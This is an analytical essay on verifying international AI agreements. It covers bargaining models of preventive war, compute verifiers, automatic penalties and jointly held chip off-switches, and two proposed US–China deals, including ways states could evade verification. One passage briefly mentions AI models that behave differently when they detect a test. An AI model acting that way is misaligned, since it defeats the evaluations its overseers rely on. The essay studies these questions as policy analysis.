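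Suppose the leader in the example can choose whether to pursue its breakthrough. If it holds back, it can keep 7 and leave the laggard 3. If the laggard would see the leader start in time to respond, starting would lead to a conflict worth only 5 to the leader, so the leader holds back. If the laggard would not see it start, the leader could collect 0.7 this period and everything from the next period on, which is worth 9.7 today. The leader would then go ahead, so a laggard that expects this attacks first.

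Checks on training runs in progress would reveal such a decision, but a developer can also grow stronger in ways the deal permits. Under a cap on computing power, its researchers can still find algorithms that get more out of the same chips. A ban on new training runs leaves it free to use a powerful model it finished the week before signing. In both cases, the verifier would report compliance while the balance of power shifted. Negotiators therefore need to ask whether the leader could still stop the shift, and whether the laggard would see the leader's decision in time to respond.

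### Would AI shift power that far?

The breakthrough in the example gives the leader a decisive advantage, a lead so large that no rival could afterwards enforce a promise against it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that AI could produce such an advantage by automating AI research. It considers a scenario with 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would take a year. The leading country might then learn to find its rivals' hidden missile launchers and submarines, or to shoot down any missiles they fired in retaliation.

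Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a state's attempt to dominate through AI before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The methods range from secretly degrading a training run to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and, at the extreme, missile strikes. Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long and the site would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this standoff already exists and restrains the superpowers without lengthy negotiations. They have little faith in treaties that are not backed by a threat of force.

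In the example's terms, the leader chooses to hold back because the laggard threatens sabotage. This works only if the laggard can recognise a dangerous project in time, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want more transparency, including inspections by AI verifiers. Another weakness of the standoff is that sabotage may involve only small losses for the two sides, which would narrow the bargaining range.

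In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon replies that a lead in AI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence. That would require either a first strike that disarmed the rival or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right without a full rehearsal, and the target could add decoys or move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled into the country. Fearon considers North Korea quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons, even though its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny by comparison.

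If he is right, the laggard's conflict value would not fall to 0 after the breakthrough. Whether it would stay above 2.22 depends on how much of its original value of 3 could be protected by nuclear weapons. They protect a country's survival better than its trade or influence abroad, and Fearon accepts that better AI might help a country seize marginal territory even from a nuclear opponent. But nuclear weapons also make the leader dangerous to attack today. If that reduced the laggard's present conflict value from 3 to 1.5, a deal would hold as long as next period's value was at least 0.56.

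*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives other reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over missiles in Cuba. According to the paper, they would be especially likely to do so if they could plainly see a rival's AI systems going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

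### When a clear view of progress prompts an attack

A verifier could supply that evidence. Patell and Guest point out that America's adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten their survival. Suppose a laggard thinks each of these claims is 60% likely if the ones before it are true. It then sees a 22% chance of losing everything next period, and otherwise expects its conflict value to stay at 3. If the leader hands over all of this period's benefit, the laggard waits, because waiting is worth more to it than conflict as long as that chance is below 26%.

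Now suppose a verifier confirms that the leader is on track. The laggard's estimated chance of losing everything rises to 36%, and it attacks. If the laggard were more fearful, the same verifier could prevent a war. A laggard that thought each of the three conditions was 70% likely would put its chance of losing everything at 34% and attack without any report, but a finding that the leader was not on track would stop it. Evidence of a rival's progress is therefore most dangerous when governments are complacent, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests they are.

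Openness can also reveal targets, as Saddam Hussein feared inspections would. Both dangers are smaller if the verifier reports only whether the leader is obeying a limit, not how close it is to a breakthrough.

A laggard may also hold back because it expects the leader's advantage to be temporary. In the example, it could accept two periods with nothing if it expected its conflict value to return to 3 in the next period, since waiting would then be worth 3.19. But the leader's power would then be about to fall. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that a state that has already developed artificial general intelligence might attack to preserve its lead.

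### Detecting a breach before it succeeds

The most direct remedy is to detect a breach early enough to stop the leader from profiting from it. Suppose the leader could complete its breakthrough nine months after abandoning a cap. The verifier needs one month to detect the breach, the laggard's government needs two to decide how to respond, and its programme needs four to restart. That leaves two months to spare. If AI then doubles the pace of the leader's research, the breakthrough takes only four and a half months and the laggard responds too late. Even instant detection would not help, because deciding and restarting alone take six months.

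The laggard could respond faster by keeping its programme ready to restart, but readiness costs money for as long as the deal lasts. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. In the example, suppose monitoring and readiness cost the two sides a combined 0.25 per period. That adds up to 2.5 over the life of the deal, more than the 2 they save by avoiding conflict, so at least one side would rather fight.

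The laggard must trust that the verifier covers every place where the leader could complete the breakthrough. It must also trust the nine-month estimate, which may be harder because the leader's own researchers may not know how close they are.

### Penalties that take effect automatically

A penalty that needs no new decision takes effect sooner, and it is harder to talk a government out of imposing it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a more drastic version for AI, in which a switch cuts the power to a country's important military data centres if sensors detect that the country has launched a first strike.

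The penalty has to outweigh what the leader could gain by breaking the deal. A leader that keeps the deal has 7 and could take 10 after the breakthrough, so the penalised assets must be worth at least 3 to it. The loss also has to matter after the breakthrough, when the leader may no longer need foreign trade or care about its reputation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage proposes graded responses with clearly specified triggers. The responses include cutting off access to new chips, tariffs, switching off chips remotely and, in extreme cases, military action. Most of these would work better against a laggard that imports its chips than against a leader whose allies make them.

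Patell and Guest's idea of depositing chips in another country would put the penalty for breaking the deal outside the leader's control. To avoid losing the chips, the leader would have to overpower both its rival and the host country at once. The host should not return the chips on a fixed date, because the leader could wait to get them back and then break the deal.

False alarms are a serious problem for any automatic penalty. If a penalty of 3 were triggered by mistake 5% of the time in each period, the leader would lose 1.5 on average over the life of the deal, three quarters of what the deal saves. A rival might also fake the signal that triggers the penalty. An emergency override would protect the leader in both cases, but the leader could also use it to escape a penalty it deserved. So the leader has to trust the sensors, and the laggard has to trust that the leader can't disable the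 penalty.

Domestic law is a milder alternative. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more say over a decision to strike first, so that a president who broke a promise of restraint would pay a political price. The law would need careful wording to cover an automated first strike. A 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an automated strike might meet neither condition. Rivals would also have to believe that a president on the verge of a decisive advantage would obey the law.

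### Moving in small steps

Slowing the shift can make peace possible even if the laggard still ends up with nothing. In the first example, suppose a treaty spreads the leader's breakthrough over four periods, so that the laggard's conflict value falls from 3 to 2.22, then to 1.36, 0.40 and finally 0. The leader gives the laggard the whole benefit for three periods and 0.40 in the fourth. These transfers are worth 3 today, as much as the laggard could get by fighting now, and the leader keeps the remaining 7. The leader never has to make a promise that it would later want to break, because it has transferred the laggard's full share by the time the laggard is powerless.

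A government is unlikely to accept powerlessness, whatever it is offered in return, so a real treaty would probably have to keep its power from declining below some minimum. The treaty could also alternate limits and payments, with a verifier confirming that each step was no larger than agreed before the next one began.

Each step must shift power only a little, and a step that looks small on paper may shift it a lot. Powell illustrates this with a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that itself provides military strength. They never fight if giving up a little land always changes the balance only a little. But land that includes a mountain pass or a river crossing can cause a jump in the balance. If the side gaining land sets the terms, a jump of any size can lead to war between patient states. If the side giving up land sets them, the jump must be larger to cause war.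 When war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, for example, the chance of victory has to change by at least 25 percentage points.

The AI equivalent of a mountain pass might be the point at which a system can carry out AI research on its own. A treaty that raised the permitted amount of computing power by 20% a year could look gradual and still take the leader past that point in one step. Both sides would have to trust their rough estimates of where such points were.

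### Sharing benefits or control

Mueller advises that rewards meant to reassure a rival should be ongoing and conditional on good behaviour. This gives the laggard a reason to keep the deal, because cheating could end the rewards. But the leader could still stop them after its breakthrough, even if the laggard had complied. To bind itself, the leader would have to hand over lasting assets that it could not take back. In the example, the laggard would need assets worth 2 on top of this period's benefit. Chips in the laggard's own territory might qualify, but they would also help it to break the deal.

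The leader could share control instead. Hendrycks and colleagues mention off-switches that rivals hold jointly, and elsewhere describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic signature. A treaty might combine these ideas by requiring signatures from both governments. The laggard would then keep some power over the leader's AI after the breakthrough. If that power made the laggard's position worth at least 2.22, the laggard would have no reason to attack.

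The laggard would have to trust that the leader had no chips outside the scheme and no way to forge a signature. The leader would have to trust the laggard not to withhold its signature until it got better terms. American companies might also resist. Mueller points out that deliberately making the American AI industry vulnerable would be hard, because it is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned.

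### AI systems that refuse to break the deal

The leader could also build AI systems that would not help it break its promises. The laggard would need to confirm what those systems aim to do, which current methods can't establish with high confidence. Even a system that reliably refused to attack another country might not be enough. Patell and Guest point out that its ordinary research could produce technologies that people could use in an attack without the AI's help. Forbidding all research with possible military uses would prevent this, but the leader would lose many of the benefits it built the AI to get.

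Patell and Guest also consider building the restriction into weapons. Their "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The laggard would have to trust that the restriction was real, that the leader was not building unrestricted replacements, and that shields made up enough of the leader's arsenal to matter. The leader would have to trust that an enemy could not trick the shields into staying locked during an attack. Negotiations over the trigger could be difficult, because each side would favour conditions that it secretly knew how to fake. A restriction on location would be easier to agree on and check, because a missile that disabled itself on crossing a rival's border would have to detect only its location, not who had started the war.

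These remedies do not have to make a breach impossible if the laggard is still unsure what the leader could or would do. The laggard that attacked after a verifier confirmed that the leader was on track still saw only a 60% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, and a 60% chance that the leader would use one against it. If several imperfect restraints together cut the second estimate to 40%, its overall chance of losing everything would fall from 36% to 24%, and it would wait. Patell and Guest think restraint is most promising in such cases. Their proposals would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the leader was on track, could gain a decisive advantage and would use it.

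## Applying the tests to two proposed agreements

The United States and China talked about AI several times in 2026, but they have agreed on little that a verifier could check. Two proposals would change that. One would make each country announce large training runs in advance, and the other would limit how fast AI systems take over AI research.

### Where the talks stand

The talks grew out of trade negotiations. In September, the Chinese and US governments discussed AI for the first time under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

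The channel is still mostly a plan. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

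Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers his remarks but mentions no arrangement for verification. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. A verifier could confirm that a particular weapons system waits for human approval, but either government could later remove that requirement or use a different system.

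Before the summit, Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round, and proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared tests would be useful groundwork for a verifier, because both sides have to accept a test before they can accept a verdict based on it.

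The governments disagree about whether to go further. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for joint discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

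Chips are another source of friction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Access to rented chips is one of the few things the United States could offer China in return for restraint. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

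Experts at a Brookings Institution discussion in October mostly recommended small steps. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges could improve safety without binding limits, for example on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said arms control was an unsuitable framework at this stage because the countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they need. A verifier could supply some of that data, but it would not make the countries agree about the risks.

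### Advance warning of large training runs

Daley built his analysis of AI verification around a hypothetical treaty between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, but neither would have to slow down. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records under national law. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong.

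The private information here is each side's plans, such as whether a large run is about to start or whether several sites will train the same model. Plans can change, so a declaration is partly a promise. The secretariat could not find out whether a declaration was accurate until the run had started.

Its verdict might be "no undeclared run above the threshold took place at the covered sites this month". This would mean little unless the secretariat added up computation across companies and countries. Otherwise, if the threshold were 100 units, a developer could split a run of 240 among three companies, each using 80, and declare nothing.

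The threshold also has to be high enough that a secret site could not easily reach it. *How to Catch a GPU* estimated that outsiders can't rule out hidden sites equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a hidden site of this size would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁷ operations, which leaves some time to find it.

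Better algorithms would make that threshold less effective over time. If they halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, the treaty would have to lower its threshold to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations after two years to cover equally capable models. The hidden site could perform that many in 72 days.

Daley thinks both countries might submit if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if responding to a surprise in an emergency would hurt them more than secrecy helps them. But the country that trains more large models gives more warnings than it receives. Suppose hiding a run is worth 12 to the country that hides it, while a surprise harms the rival by 30. If each country makes one large run a year, the treaty leaves each better off by 18. If the leader makes three and the laggard makes one, the leader gives up 36 to avoid a single harm of 30,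 so it loses 6. The laggard gains 78, which is more than enough to compensate the leader, perhaps by accepting a lower threshold for its own runs.

Daley notes that a real treaty would also need the cooperation of other states that host the relevant chips and cloud services. Otherwise, a Chinese or American developer could train a large model in a country that reports nothing to the secretariat.

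Even with a complete and honest declaration, a rival country could not predict what the model will be able to do, because its developer doesn't know either. Some advances would produce no warning. Daley gives the example of reasoning models, which can gain new abilities by using more computation to answer each question, without a new training run. A country that received no declarations for six months might wrongly conclude that its rival had made no progress.

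A declaration is also not reliable evidence of why a country wants the model, or of what the country that receives the warning will do. The recipient might strengthen its cyber defences, start a larger run of its own or try to sabotage the declared run. The two governments could use their new incident channel to ask each other about a declared run, but neither would have to believe the answers.

To check the declarations, the secretariat might need to know how a site's chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. Daley warns that this could reveal which facilities support national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training. A rival's spies could also learn from advance notice when to look for a new model to steal. Nobody has measured these risks in a working system, but they should be lower than under a treaty that limits research, since the secretariat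 mainly needs to know the size of a run.

Countries should also be less tempted to cheat. The treaty permits every declared run, so a country that hides one gains only surprise. Surprise could still matter a lot if the country expected the run to give it a decisive lead, and Daley accepts that a leader who expected that would have no reason to join.

A country might also cheat if it expected the secretariat to notice too late. Suppose an undeclared run takes 90 days. The first records reach the secretariat after 30 days, analysts need another 30 to see that something is wrong, and arranging an inspection takes 45 more. The secretariat confirms the violation on day 105, when the developer has finished the model and may have copied it. According to Daley, such a system provides information too late to serve as a warning.

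### A limit on the pace of automated research

*Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from employees of AI companies, asked for the tools to slow automated AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the letter's case in a report with 23 recommendations for US policy. IFP puts the number of signatories at over 1,300, more than an earlier count of 1,171, presumably because people kept signing.

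IFP breaks the letter's case into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response. The letter gives no specific justification for any of them. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but considers the other two claims hard to measure and impossible to rule out.

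IFP also thought "pacing" was too vague and proposed a definition. The government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to other work, such as spreading the use of existing AI or research that made further automation safer. AI might still improve much faster under this definition than it does today. Neither the letter nor IFP's proposal is a draft treaty, so a mutual limit would have to extend this idea to China.

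The private information in this case is how much of a company's research AI already does, and how much difference that makes. Much of the evidence comes from the companies. In one Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. IFP argues that policymakers need more than open letters and companies' private studies. Several of its recommendations would help the US government find out what American companies are doing. Until the government knows that, it can't give China an accurate account of their pace, even if it wants to.

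A verdict on speed would be imprecise, as METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration showed. A verdict on how a company uses its chips would be easier to state, but negotiators would have to choose the limit carefully. If the limit were 20% of a company's computing power, a company with 1,000 units could use 200 for automated research. If its total grew to 1,500, it could use 300, so its research could speed up without a violation. A fixed limit of 200 units would prevent that increase, though better algorithms would still get more research out of the same chips.

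The company would also have a reason to relabel capability work as safety research, which IFP's definition encourages. An experiment on how a model learns can serve both purposes, so a verifier could confirm which program was running and still not know why the researchers were running it.

Many of the people who would have to obey the limit say they support the general idea. Besides Altman and Amodei, IFP lists Jack Clark of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, as having publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of AI development. That is a much smaller commitment than letting a rival's verifier inspect their research. The US government is less willing. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

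China's willingness is harder to judge. IFP recommends that the United States use the new dialogue to develop guidelines with China for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. It also recommends that the United States tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools to extend its lead and gain time and leverage. Chinese commentators objected to the same combination when Amodei proposed it. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. If China is closing the gap this fast, it may see little reason to accept a limit that keeps it in second place. But benchmark scores are weak evidence of what unreleased models can do or how far each country has automated its research.

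Nobody knows how fast AI research will be automated or what effect that will have. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that it could be fully automated by 2028, while a simple METR model puts the automation of over 99% of research tasks at 2032. Evidence also conflicted on whether partial automation had already sped up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks showed a faster trend with its Mythos models, but independent benchmarks by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's later finding at Anthropic is evidence that progress had sped up, but only at that company. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the present trend, for example if developers run short of data.

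This shared uncertainty could make a deal easier to sign. IFP suggests that people who disagree about how far automation will go might still agree on what should happen if it reaches a specific threshold. Suppose a government would lose 50 by moving resources out of automated research. If it sees only a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, its expected loss from the deal is 5, so it might sign for a modest concession. But once its companies reach the threshold, it faces the full loss of 50.

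The government would then have to restrain its companies just when their research was most productive, and its rival would know this from the start. Public opinion could instead push the government towards stricter limits. IFP warns that if the risks become visible, governments may respond to a backlash with badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. So a rival can't be sure whether the government will do less than it promised or more.

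Verifying a limit on research would require both sides to reveal sensitive information. A Chinese or American inspector with access like METR's would see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report to keep it from competitors.

Tools that reveal less are still at an early stage. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, provide hardware for testing, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation. That would avoid the need to admit inspectors, but an outside observer would have trouble telling automated research from ordinary commercial use.

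Besides the advantage of surprise, a developer that breaks a pace limit keeps the results of its extra research and can use them to do more research. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete is doubling roughly every seven months. If a treaty limited everyone to that pace and one developer secretly progressed twice as fast, its models would handle tasks twice as long as its rivals' after seven months and eight times as long after 21. The developer closest to full automation would have the most to gain. A developer might also break the limit without its government's knowledge, so each government would have to police its own companies as well as its rival.

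### Which proposal is closer to working

The warning agreement is more realistic because it requires less information and gives the parties less to gain by cheating. The table gives the main answer for each proposal and marks it as based on evidence, based on theory alone, or unknown.

| Question | Advance warning of training runs | Limit on automated research |
|---|---|---|
| What is private? | Timing and size of planned runs. **Evidence** | How much AI speeds up research. **Evidence** |
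| What would a verdict say? | No undeclared run above the threshold at covered sites. **Theory only** | A verdict on speed would be imprecise. **Evidence**, from one company |
| Who would submit? | The laggard, and a leader that expects no lasting monopoly. **Theory only** | Some executives support the idea and Trump opposes global rules. **Evidence**. China's position is **unknown** |
| What stays uncertain to everyone? | What the new model will be able to do. **Evidence** | How far automation will speed up progress. **Evidence**, which conflicts |
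| What do resolve and intentions leave open? | How the warned country will react. **Unknown** | Whether a government will act once its companies reach the threshold. **Unknown** |
| What does access cost? | Clues to military work and training methods. **Theory only** | Research methods that competitors could copy. **Evidence**, from Anthropic's redactions |
| Who gains from breaking the deal? | A country that expects a decisive lead from a hidden run. **Theory only** | The developer closest to full automation. **Theory only** |

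Having chips report during a run, which Daley considers essential, would improve the warning agreement most. In the 90-day example, daily reports would let the secretariat confirm the violation on day 76 instead of day 105, even if the analysis and inspection took as long as before. That would leave two weeks to stop the run, and a faster inspection procedure would leave more. Hidden sites would still send no reports, but a country would probably need the chips in its declared data centres for its largest possible run.

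The most useful change to the pace limit would be to verify the work developers are supposed to do, rather than the research they are supposed to limit. A treaty could require a company with 1,000 units of computing power to use at least 600 to serve released models to outside customers. That would leave at most 400 units for research of any kind, and the verifier would examine only the 600. This fits IFP's definition of pacing, which includes a shift towards wider use of AI. Nobody would need to separate safety research from other research, or show either to a rival.

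The company could still cheat by inventing customers and submitting its own research tasks under their names, so the verifier would need evidence of who the customers were. The two countries would also need a reliable count of each other's chips, since a limit of 400 units would do little to restrict the company if it had another 500 elsewhere.
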